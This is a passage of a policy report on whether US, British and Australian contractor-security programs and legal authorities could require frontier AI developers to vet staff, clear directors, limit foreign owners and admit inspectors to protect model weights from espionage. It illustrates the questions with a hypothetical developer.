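The argument that the program helps detect spies is stronger for some kinds of spying than for others. Reporting duties give investigators records of travel, foreign contacts and colleagues' concerns that an ordinary employer might never collect. These records are most useful once investigators have a reason to look at someone. The Mak and Chung cases seem to have begun with federal investigators, and Snowden publicly identified himself. To get this benefit, a frontier developer would need people to read the reports and compare them with activity on its own network.

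The difference between Mak and Ding looks largest in their sentences, which were more than 24 years for Mak and less than one for Ding. Mak's sentence did not result from his clearance. Prosecutors relied on export law and on proof that he was working for a foreign government, and they failed to prove that Ding was. Williams received more than seven years for trade secret theft, the same kind of crime for which Ding was convicted. The value of what they took, the buyers and the facts of each case could explain much of the difference in sentences.

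Classifying model weights could make more difference than clearing staff. Classified files are marked, and anyone who handles them has signed a nondisclosure agreement, so a thief can hardly claim not to have known that they were protected. The government charged Snowden under the Espionage Act without alleging that a foreign state had paid him. If weights were classified, prosecutors might not need to prove the link to Beijing that they could not prove in Ding's case. But a conviction does not recover a stolen file, and Snowden has avoided trial by living in Russia since 2013.

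An experiment would be better than old cases for judging whether the program's methods would make weights harder to steal, the question that matters most to developers. Officials could have the same team of government hackers attack a sample of approved contractor systems and the clusters of developers that agreed to take part, with equal time and the same tools for each. The results would roughly compare their defenses against outsiders but would reveal much less about insiders, because no ethical test can measure how many employees would betray their company for $4 million.

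## What legal authority could impose these duties

A cleared contractor admits inspectors because it signed an agreement to do so. Without such an agreement, a developer can refuse them entry unless a law requires it to admit them, and Congress has not passed one that covers every frontier developer. Officials could try to use older statutes written for factories, exports, patents or nuclear data, but most would give them only some of the contractor program's powers.

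### Why privately trained weights are not classified

Classifying the weights could bring them under the contractor program, which already protects classified information. The White House's *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009) sets the rules for classification. An official must identify the harm that disclosure would do and place the information in one of eight categories. The information must also be something that "is owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the US government.

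A leading model could easily meet every condition except the last. It could fall under the category "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", and an official could describe what a foreign intelligence service would do with a model that can break into power companies' computer systems. But if Calder, the imaginary developer, trained its model with investors' money, the government neither owns the model nor ordered it. An agency that buys access gets the right to use the model, but Calder still owns the weights.

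That would change if an agency paid Calder to train a model, because Calder would then have produced the weights "for" the government. Officials might also argue that a rule limiting who can reach the weights puts them under government control, but that argument is circular, because officials would need some other authority to make the rule. Calder's research methods have some further protection, because the order forbids officials to classify basic research "not clearly related to the national security" or to classify anything to restrain competition.

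A president could delete the ownership condition without Congress. But an executive order mainly directs officials, and classifying information as Top Secret would not by itself require a company that had never agreed to protect classified information to buy a safe or have its engineers cleared.

### Conditions in government contracts

Congress has already told the Pentagon to write security conditions for AI suppliers. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, orders the secretary of defense to develop a security framework and "require covered entities to implement the best practices" in it. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The section covers anyone who develops, stores or hosts AI for the department under "a contract or other agreement", which appears to include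 the flexible prototype deals the Pentagon signed with developers in 2025.

The definition of what suppliers must protect is unusually broad, covering any AI system the department acquires and "all associated components" of its development, such as model weights, source code, training data and methods. If the Pentagon buys the same model that Calder sells to the public, the weights on Calder's commercial servers are arguably part of the system the Pentagon bought. A more capable model not yet sold to the Pentagon would probably fall outside the section, even though a spy might want it more. The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems.

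Section 1513 leaves much to the secretary, who must weigh better security against slower AI development. It sets no deadline for the framework, only for a progress report to Congress, due in June 2026. It mentions insider threats in the department's workforce, but not clearances for a developer's employees, approval of its directors or limits on its owners. The secretary could add such conditions through other contract terms, and a developer could refuse them by giving up the contract.

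The government's power as a buyer also has legal limits. The Biden administration required federal contractors' employees to be vaccinated against Covid-19, and several appeals courts upheld orders blocking the rule because procurement law did not clearly authorize it. A president who used ordinary procurement law to control a developer's whole business could face the same objection. Section 1513 gives the Pentagon a firmer legal basis, at least for the systems it buys. The Pentagon can use a supply chain designation to exclude a supplier, as it did with Anthropic, but not to manage the supplier's security.

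Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). These companies would have to disclose who can reach their model weights, report a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The bill also provides for security guidance, which companies would not have to follow. It was still a proposal in October 2026.

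### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 applies whether or not a company has a government contract. Under 50 U.S.C. 4817, the Commerce Department can impose "interim controls" on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including by notifying a single company by letter that it needs a license. A separate regulation, 15 CFR 744.22, permits such letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Commerce cited both provisions in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which it withdrew after 18 days.

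Export law is most useful where foreign investment review does not apply. Calder needs no approval from CFIUS to rent computers in the Gulf, but copying the weights of its best model onto them would send technology abroad. If the Commerce Department put the weights under export controls, it could refuse a license or allow the copy only with guards, logs and limits on local staff. Calder would also need permission before its Indian administrator handled the files or its Japanese director received a technical briefing that revealed how to build the model.

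Export law is much weaker against an American insider. Calder can give a US citizen full access without a license, and the law does not require Calder to check that person's debts or foreign contacts first. The employee breaks the law only by sending the weights to Beijing, which is too late to prevent the loss. Export law also does not let Commerce approve Calder's directors or limit the size of an investor's stake.

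Lawyers disagree about how far the 2018 act extends. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the authority for the June letter "plausible" while the facts were still unclear. The customer who sued argued in the complaint that the letter "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest" (quoted in War on the Rocks). In the letter, Commerce treated the model itself as controlled technology, which Mayer Brown notes it had never done before. The letter also did not identify which controlled items the model was needed to develop, produce or use, although the statute defines technology in those terms.

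The procedure was also contentious. Section 4817 describes an interagency process for identifying emerging technologies. But S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. A company challenging one usually has to show that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded the statute, which is harder than showing that they acted unreasonably.

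Rules about model weights would have a stronger legal basis than rules about using a model over the internet. Harvard Law Review notes that export regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though an expert can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. That weakens the argument that, because users might copy a model's abilities through distillation, access to the model amounts to access to its technology. The Remote Access Security Act, pending in June 2026, would let Commerce regulate remote access directly. For weights, Commerce could use a temporary category on its control list that Mayer Brown suggests for AI models, which would subject all developers to the same published rule.

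A developer that publishes its weights could avoid much of this, because the regulations generally exempt published software. Massey (2025) makes the related point in *AI Foundation Models and National Security* that investment and export rules apply to transactions, so they can miss software that developers give away.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put military orders ahead of a company's other work and "require acceptance and performance" of them. Invoking the act was one of the threats Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made against Anthropic. The government could use this priority power to make Calder supply a model, but companies can normally insist on their usual terms of sale, and the provision contains no mention of vetting staff or replacing directors.

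A second power lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as national defense requires. An ambitious lawyer might argue that those words let the president reserve scarce computing power for developers with good security. But courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, and judges might doubt that Congress meant a law about production to create a security regime for AI. The government also cannot use the act to seize a developer's weights. Congress let the power to requisition property lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

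The Defense Production Act's best tool for this purpose is its power to gather information, including by inspecting a company's records and its "premises or property". President Biden relied on the act in October 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs, including who possessed the model weights and how the developers protected them. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Officials could use a new version to learn which developers had poor security, but it would not by itself make those developers improve.

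Congress set most of the Defense Production Act's powers to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), so their use after that date depends on renewal. A bill described in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, also from the Congressional Research Service, would extend the powers by five years and revise some of them. When the powers lapsed in autumn 2025, agencies could not issue new priority contracts but could continue existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. CFIUS's authority comes from the same act but does not expire with the rest.

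### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who declares an emergency regulate or block dealings involving property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest." The emergency must involve an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. A Chinese campaign to steal model weights would probably qualify. The act is permanent, though each emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

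A president could use the act to stop a Gulf fund from buying Calder's shares or to prohibit the lease on its data center. Making Calder run background checks on Americans in San Francisco would be much harder to justify. Officials could argue that the Japanese group's 15 percent stake gives a foreigner an interest in everything Calder owns, but that reading would let a president manage almost any large public company. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held that the act's power to regulate imports did not include tariffs, which suggests the justices would resist a reading this broad.

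The act also contains the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from restricting trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. The law is unsettled on whether that phrase covers a model or its answers. Harvard Law Review considers the emergency act an even weaker basis than export law for the June letter, partly because the existing emergency over communications technology concerns foreign products entering the United States.

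### Patent secrecy and nuclear secrets

Two statutes let the government impose secrecy on private ideas. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must order an invention kept secret if a defense agency concludes that publishing it "would be detrimental to the national security". The order can apply even if the inventor has no government contract. It normally lasts a year, and the government can renew it. An inventor who obeys the order can seek compensation for the harm it causes, but one who violates it can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

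The act remains in force, and thousands of secrecy orders are active. But it applies to inventions in patent applications, and Calder has no reason to submit its weights to the Patent Office. Calder might apply for a patent on a new training method, and an order could then forbid it to disclose the method. If it kept the method as a trade secret instead, the Patent Office would have nothing to review. An order also would not allow the government to inspect Calder's data centers or remove a foreign director.

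The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 goes further. It defines "Restricted Data" as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless officials have declassified the data. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is secret without any official's decision, even if a private scientist produces it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulation, *Facility Security Clearance and Safeguarding of National Security Information and Restricted Data*, applies the act to companies the commission licenses and covers facility clearances, key personnel, inspections and criminal penalties. Congress also barred foreign-controlled companies from holding reactor licenses, though it relaxed that rule for many allied investors in 2024.

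If Calder's model worked out an important detail of a nuclear bomb, its answer could be Restricted Data even if Calder had never seen a government document. It is less clear whether the weights would also be Restricted Data, because when Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Act, it had no reason to consider a file that can produce a secret without containing a readable copy of it. The act provides no authority over a model whose main danger is hacking or biology. It is more useful as evidence that Congress can attach contractor-style duties to privately created information.

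### What Congress has done and might do

For developers without government contracts, Congress has so far chosen guidance, which they are not required to follow. Section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 act directs the NSA to write advice on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The subjects of an intelligence bill's version of this "AI Security Playbook" include model weights, insider threats, clearance decisions and counterintelligence, according to a ClearanceJobs article. The fiscal 2026 act's other main AI security provisions, sections 1512 and 1533, concern the Pentagon's own systems and how it assesses models.

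The fiscal 2027 defense bill could change several of the powers described here. By mid-October 2026, it had passed the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The Senate committee's version would extend ownership checks to smaller Pentagon contracts, and a proposed amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would rewrite parts of the Defense Production Act.

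The FRONTIER Act would come closer to a general duty. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since its referral to two House committees that day. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems.

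The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The main duties apply to developers that, over three years, have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. These developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework that describes their "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights", and hire an independent auditor every year. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers would report theft of weights to the under secretary as a "critical safety incident".

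These provisions would bind a developer that sells nothing to the government, but they are not designed mainly to stop espionage. The framework must address catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A theft that helped China catch up might not meet that definition. The framework provisions also do not require developers to clear employees or directors, or to limit foreign owners.

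Other bills show how long Congress has considered the subject without acting. S. 5616, introduced in the previous Congress, had a section on cybersecurity standards for frontier developers and died when that Congress ended in January 2025. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal later proposed compulsory testing by the Energy Department before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The June 2026 executive order on AI cannot easily substitute for legislation, because it states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

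Congress almost certainly has the power to impose these duties, because developers sell across state lines and to foreign customers, and the Constitution lets Congress regulate both kinds of commerce. A new statute could assign each duty to a named agency and set penalties that do not depend on a contract, but it would have to respect the Bill of Rights.

### Speech

A security law would restrict speech most clearly if it stopped a developer from publishing its weights or a researcher from publishing a method. Courts are very suspicious of orders that prevent publication in advance. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. But in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge temporarily blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb under the Atomic Energy Act. The government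 dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether "born secret" rules are constitutional.

Export controls on encryption led to a closer dispute. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel held that source code was speech and that requiring a license to publish it was unconstitutional. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never replaced it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another court agreed that code could be speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did.

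The government would rely on *Corley* to argue that a law could restrict weights because of what they let a computer do. It would add that people read source code to understand an idea, but nobody reads billions of weights for that purpose. This argument is convincing for a developer that already keeps its weights secret, since a duty to guard them would not stop it from saying anything it wanted to say. It is less convincing for a company that publishes weights so that others can study them. It fails for a researcher's paper explaining a new training method, because the paper is ordinary speech and the government would need evidence of grave and specific harm to restrict it.

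### Property and ownership

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property and that an agency could owe a company money for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. If federal testers copied Calder's weights and shared them with another company, Calder would have a strong claim for compensation. A duty to store the weights securely is different, because Calder would still have them and could keep selling access. The government would compare it to the security rules for chemical plants, which cost owners money without taking their plants away.

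Presidents cannot avoid this problem by acting alone. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because no statute authorized it.

Limits on foreign owners have strong recent support from *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The Court accepted the government's concern about Americans' data. But Congress had named a foreign adversary and gathered evidence about one company, and a law forcing out a passive Japanese or Canadian investor would need a different justification. Owners also have a right to respond to the evidence against them. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), an appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company should have seen the unclassified evidence before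 losing its investment.

### Inspections and background checks

Contractors consent to inspections, but a company that has not consented can invoke the Fourth Amendment. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if the owner refused them entry. The Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it declined to add hotels to the only four it had recognized: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards.

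Frontier AI has no long history of close regulation, though the government could argue that, like mining, it is unusually dangerous. The government may not need to win that argument, because inspectors can get an administrative warrant by showing that they chose a site under a reasonable plan, without evidence that the company has done anything wrong. A law that used such warrants and let developers challenge demands for records beforehand would probably survive a court challenge. The delay from these steps would matter little for a yearly inspection but more for an urgent search after a suspected theft.

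Background checks raise the most difficult questions, because the cases that favor the government mostly concern its own work. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld personal questions to contract employees at a government laboratory, stressing that the government was managing its own operations, which it would not be doing with Calder's engineers. In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the Court struck down a law that barred members of Communist organizations from working in defense plants, because it punished association regardless of whether the person or the job was dangerous. Rules that excluded everyone with relatives in China could meet a similar objection.

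William Greene, an executive at a Navy contractor, lost his industrial security clearance and his job because of statements by informants he could not question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court held that officials needed explicit authority from the president or Congress to use such a procedure. Lawmakers who want to vet the employees administering model weights should therefore specify which jobs the checks cover, what evidence counts and how a rejected employee can appeal.

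### Which powers could impose which duties

The table applies each power to a frontier developer. The entry for the Defense Production Act assumes that its powers are in force.

| Power | Vet staff | Clear directors | Limit foreign owners | Admit inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract conditions | Yes, while the contract lasts | Yes, while the contract lasts | Yes, while the contract lasts | Yes, while the contract lasts |
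| Export controls | Foreign staff who handle controlled technology | No | Only their access to technology | Mainly to check exports and records |
| Defense Production Act | No clear power | No | Only through CFIUS | Yes, to gather information |
| Emergency economic powers | Doubtful | No | Yes, by blocking transactions | Mainly records of foreign dealings |
| Invention Secrecy Act | No | No | No | No |
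| Atomic Energy Act | Those with access to nuclear secrets | Yes, at companies that hold nuclear secrets | Yes, at companies that hold nuclear secrets | Yes, at companies that hold nuclear secrets |
| New statute | Yes, with a fair appeal | Probably | Yes, with evidence of a security risk | Yes, with warrants if the company refuses |

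## How Britain and Australia clear their contractors

If Congress wrote a security law for frontier developers, it could copy only parts of the American contractor program. Britain and Australia protect many of the same kinds of secrets with programs that work differently. Britain clears a company's premises and requires a minimum share of its directors to be British, while Australia admits companies that have no classified work yet.

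### List X and the British facility clearance

British officials used to call a company that kept classified material on its own premises a "List X" contractor. The term applied to a particular site, according to the UK government's *Industrial Security departmental responsibilities* (2018), so a large manufacturer could have several List X sites. The status is now called a facility security clearance. The Industry Security Assurance Centre, part of the Ministry of Defence, decides whether to grant it for defense contracts. More than 700 sites hold the clearance, according to the Government Security Centres (2025).

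The Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024) sets out the British rules. As in the United States, a company cannot apply for its own clearance and needs a sponsor. The sponsor can be a government department, a cleared supplier with the department's agreement, an international body such as NATO, or a foreign government that has a security agreement with Britain. Officials may not favor cleared companies when shortlisting bidders, but they cannot award the contract until the winner's site is cleared.

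A site needs clearance only if it will hold material classified Secret or above, or material that a foreign partner has classified Confidential or above. If Harrow Lane, the imaginary scheduling company, were British and its programmers did all their classified work at an air base, the programmers would need clearances but its office would not. A company can sponsor its own employees' clearances if it obtains a separate status, which requires at least 20 cleared people or the expectation of having that many within three years, according to the Ministry of Defence's *IPSA Accreditation Guide* (2021). Harrow Lane has forty employees, so it might have too few cleared people to qualify and have to rely on its customer to sponsor them.

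Australia makes a similar exception for work done inside defense facilities on the department's own systems. The American program makes no such exception, so DCSA oversees about 8,000 sites that hold no classified material. If the United States adopted the British rule, DCSA's inspectors could spend far more of their time on the companies that do hold it.

Each British contractor must make one director responsible for security, though the whole board keeps contractual responsibility. This "board-level contact" must be a British national, hold a clearance, and be senior enough to get problems fixed. The contact approves the company's security instructions and tells the government about changes in ownership. A facility security controller, who must also be British and cleared, runs security from day to day, trains staff, and makes sure breaches are investigated. Dual nationals can usually fill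 either post.

In Britain, at least half of a cleared contractor's directors must be British nationals who legally reside in the United Kingdom. If the split is even, the chair must be British and have a casting vote. The ministry can demand a British majority for work on critical infrastructure or at sites with a lot of classified material. American rules set no nationality quota for an ordinary contractor's board. Calder, the hypothetical developer, could exclude seven of its nine directors from classified information, and most of those seven could be foreigners under the American rules. An American developer could meet the British rule without changing its main board, because the ministry also accepts a UK management board with the right membership.

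The British test for foreign influence closely resembles the American one, but it asks whether a foreign interest could direct the company in a way "contrary to the national security interests of the UK". That wording doesn't depend on access to classified information, so an official could apply it to an investor who might obtain a developer's model weights. The remedies are simpler than the graduated agreements used in the US, and rely mainly on contract terms and the quota of British directors. The quota is easy to check, but a foreign owner may still be able to choose and dismiss those directors. A cleared company must also report, in advance if possible, any foreign purchase that would take an investor to 5 percent of its stock.

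The ministry treats a company's clearance as sensitive information, which the company may disclose only to government staff and other cleared suppliers. If the ministry had cleared a frontier developer's London office, the public would not normally find out.

### AI under Britain's investment law

Britain screens investments under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which requires buyers to notify the government before they gain control of companies in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. A buyer must notify when its shares or votes will pass 25 percent, pass 50 percent or reach 75 percent, or when it will gain the right to pass or block company resolutions, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors* (2026). Completing such a deal without approval is a crime, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

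Naming AI directly avoids a difficulty in American law, where CFIUS's powers over small stakes depend partly on export control lists that have no specific entry for model weights. But the British definition also covered companies that only used AI as a tool. In March 2026, the UK government promised in *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026) to limit the category to companies that create or modify AI systems. Some companies and lawyers had asked for a threshold based on computing power, but the announced changes do not include one. The change needs new regulations, which the government had not made by late September, according to RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*.

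The act also covers British buyers, whereas CFIUS can review only foreign ones. In the year to March 2026, the government received 1,324 notifications and opened 60 detailed reviews, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). According to RUSI, British buyers were involved in 52 percent of those reviews, Chinese buyers in 30 percent and American buyers in 23 percent, with some deals counted more than once. The government imposed conditions on eight deals and blocked one, a Chinese-backed purchase of assets from the British company Versarien. That deal covered intangible assets as well as physical ones, so the act can stop a sale of technology even if the company is not sold.

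The act also covers cleared contractors, as "critical suppliers to government". Its main weakness for frontier developers is the 25 percent threshold for compulsory notification. SoftBank's stake in OpenAI, which was to reach about 13 percent in 2026, would fall well below it.

### Joining Australia's program without a contract

Australia's Defence Industry Security Program has existed in some form since 1978, according to iTnews' *Defence blind on contractor security clearances*. Any Australian business that wants to supply the military can apply for membership, even if it has no contract, according to the Department of Defence's *Defence Industry Security Program* (2026). A company must be a member if it needs classified material on its own premises, handles weapons, guards defense bases, or signs a contract that requires membership.

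Officials assess four areas: governance, personnel security, physical security, and information and cyber security. Each area has four levels, from Entry Level to Level 3, with higher levels for more highly classified information. A company can hold different levels in different areas, but its governance level must match the highest of the other three. A company without a contract should apply for Entry Level in all four, because the higher levels require a justification such as work on a classified project.

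This removes part of the difficulty American newcomers face. An Australian company like Harrow Lane could appoint its security staff, have officials check its owners and fix its weaknesses before bidding for any contract. Membership is free, though the company pays for any improvements it needs. A government could use the same approach to examine a frontier developer before deciding whether to share secrets with it.

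Every member needs a chief security officer, who must be a director or senior executive able to get an Australian clearance. A security officer handles the daily work, and one person can hold both posts. The Department of Defence's *Requirements of a DISP Member* (2026) also requires an annual security report, which an Australian board or equivalent body made up of Australian citizens must agree to before the company submits it. A developer with an international board would probably need a separate committee for this.

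Australian officials check for foreign ownership, control or influence before admitting a company. A company that fails this check is ineligible however good its technology is, according to *DISP membership*, a guide by the law firm MinterEllison. Officials may also consider a company's reliance on foreign suppliers and its business with countries whose interests conflict with those of Australia or its allies. Members must then report changes of control, joint ventures and significant dealings with foreign companies, and the hiring of foreign nationals. The Department of Defence also tells them to keep a register of "all contacts with foreign nationals, official and unofficial". Read literally, this would require a developer with many foreign researchers to log everyday conversations between colleagues.

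One of Australia's cybersecurity rules covers ordinary business computers. Members must apply eight basic defenses, at the second maturity level or higher, to every corporate system they use to correspond with the department. American inspectors, by contrast, authorize only a contractor's classified systems. The Australian rule would protect a developer's email but probably not its training cluster, which has no reason to correspond with the department.

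Australia can also make membership a condition of approving a foreign investment. The company then takes on a contractor's duties because of who is buying into it, even if it has no classified contract. An American version would let CFIUS approve the Japanese group's stake in Calder on condition that Calder join the contractor program and accept regular inspections. DCSA would need new authority to admit a company without a sponsor.

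### What Australia's auditors found

In September 2021 the Australian National Audit Office concluded that the Department of Defence's management of contractors' duties was only "partially effective" and gave the department no assurance that its contractor security program worked. At least nine contractors had worked on classified programs without the required accreditation, according to Sadler, in *Significant flaws found in Defence’s contractor security vetting*. The department had known about the problems since late 2019, iTnews reported. It also had no clear procedure for dealing with companies that broke the rules, according to the defense magazine ADBR.

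Much of the failure lay with the government's own buyers. Contract managers decide whether a supplier needs membership, and the department had at least 1,500 of them. The department could not tell the auditors the exact number or assure them that all those who needed training in the program had completed it, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Review of the contract administration of the DISP*. A security rule for AI developers that depended on government contracts could fail in the same way if buyers in many offices had to apply it.

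The department then revised its training for contract managers. Its current rules require them to notify the program's office when they engage a company that needs membership. Officials should respond to violations informally at first, then move on to formal advice, extra monitoring, and restricting or terminating membership. They select members for desk audits according to risk and also conduct "deep-dive" audits, which include inspecting documents. These rules address the auditors' main criticisms, but only another audit could establish whether contract managers follow them.

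### The three programs compared

| | United States | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | Agency or cleared company | Department, cleared supplier, foreign government or international body | None needed at Entry Level; higher levels need a justification |
| Board duties | Chair and chief executive normally cleared; others can be excluded | One cleared director responsible for security; half the board British | Cleared director or executive as chief security officer; citizens agree to the annual report |
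| Foreign ownership | Graduated agreements, from a board resolution to a voting trust | Contract terms and British directors; notice at 5 percent | Checks before entry; members report changes and foreign dealings |
| Inspection | Every 12 or 18 months under policy, but often late | Every year for Top Secret sites, every two years for Secret | Annual self-report; audits chosen by risk |
| Penalties | Loss of clearance; prosecution for deliberate mishandling | Contract penalties, loss of clearance, prosecution | Limits on membership, suspension or termination; action for breach of contract |

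All three governments rely heavily on the threat of lost business, and their programs protect the government's information rather than the company's own. The Ministry of Defence says suppliers can use its baseline controls to protect their own technology, but it does not require them to.

### Recognizing an ally's clearances

Security agreements between governments let each government rely on the other's vetting of companies and people. The Ministry of Defence's *Subcontracting or Collaborating on Classified UK MOD Programmes* (2026) sets out how this works for British contracts. If a British contractor wants a foreign company to do Secret work, the ministry must approve, and the foreign site must already hold a facility clearance. The host country's security authority then oversees the work. The subcontract sets the security conditions, because Britain does not use its own secrecy laws to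 impose them. Australia waives membership in its industry security program for companies whose foreign accreditation it recognizes under such an agreement.

Recognition avoids a second investigation, but it does not entitle a company to see classified information. The Ministry of Defence approves each project separately, and its approval is not an export license. A British engineer who wants to discuss classified work at an American site must apply for permission at least 35 working days ahead, according to the ministry's *Industry Security Assurance Centre*. If no Pentagon official is named as a contact for the visit, the American company needs an export license or a similar approval.

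Allies also differ on when a site needs clearance. A British company can hold information marked Official-Sensitive, a marking below Secret, without a facility clearance. The Netherlands, Israel, Greece, Hungary and Slovakia require their companies to have one to hold the same British material.

Suppose Calder opens a laboratory in London with 200 researchers. Its American facility clearance would not cover the site. If the British military wanted Secret work done there, the defence ministry would have to sponsor the laboratory, and Calder's British subsidiary would need enough British directors. The British government could clear British researchers, who would normally be ineligible for American clearances. They could then adapt Calder's model for British forces, but they could not read classified American reports about that model unless the United States agreed to release them. Neither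 country's contractor rules would protect the weights of Calder's next commercial model, even though all 200 researchers might work with them.

The agreements would not help Calder's Japanese investor. Japan belongs to the Multinational Industrial Security Working Group, whose members have simplified some visits to each other's sites, but it is not among the four countries whose investors get special treatment from CFIUS. Trusting Japan's government to vet an engineer is different from letting a Japanese company help run an American company. In Britain, the investor's 15 percent stake would be too small to require notification unless it came with power over company resolutions.

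Calder's data center in the Gulf would be the hardest part to fit into these arrangements. Under the British approach, the host country's authority would oversee security there, but that state owns the landlord and 9 percent of Calder. A site in Britain or Australia would have a more independent overseer, though only for classified work. Australia's rules offer a more direct test, because they forbid members to store the department's data where foreign governments can get access to it. If Congress applied that test to model weights, the Gulf site would fail. Many sites in allied countries might fail too, because their governments can usually order companies on their territory to hand over data.
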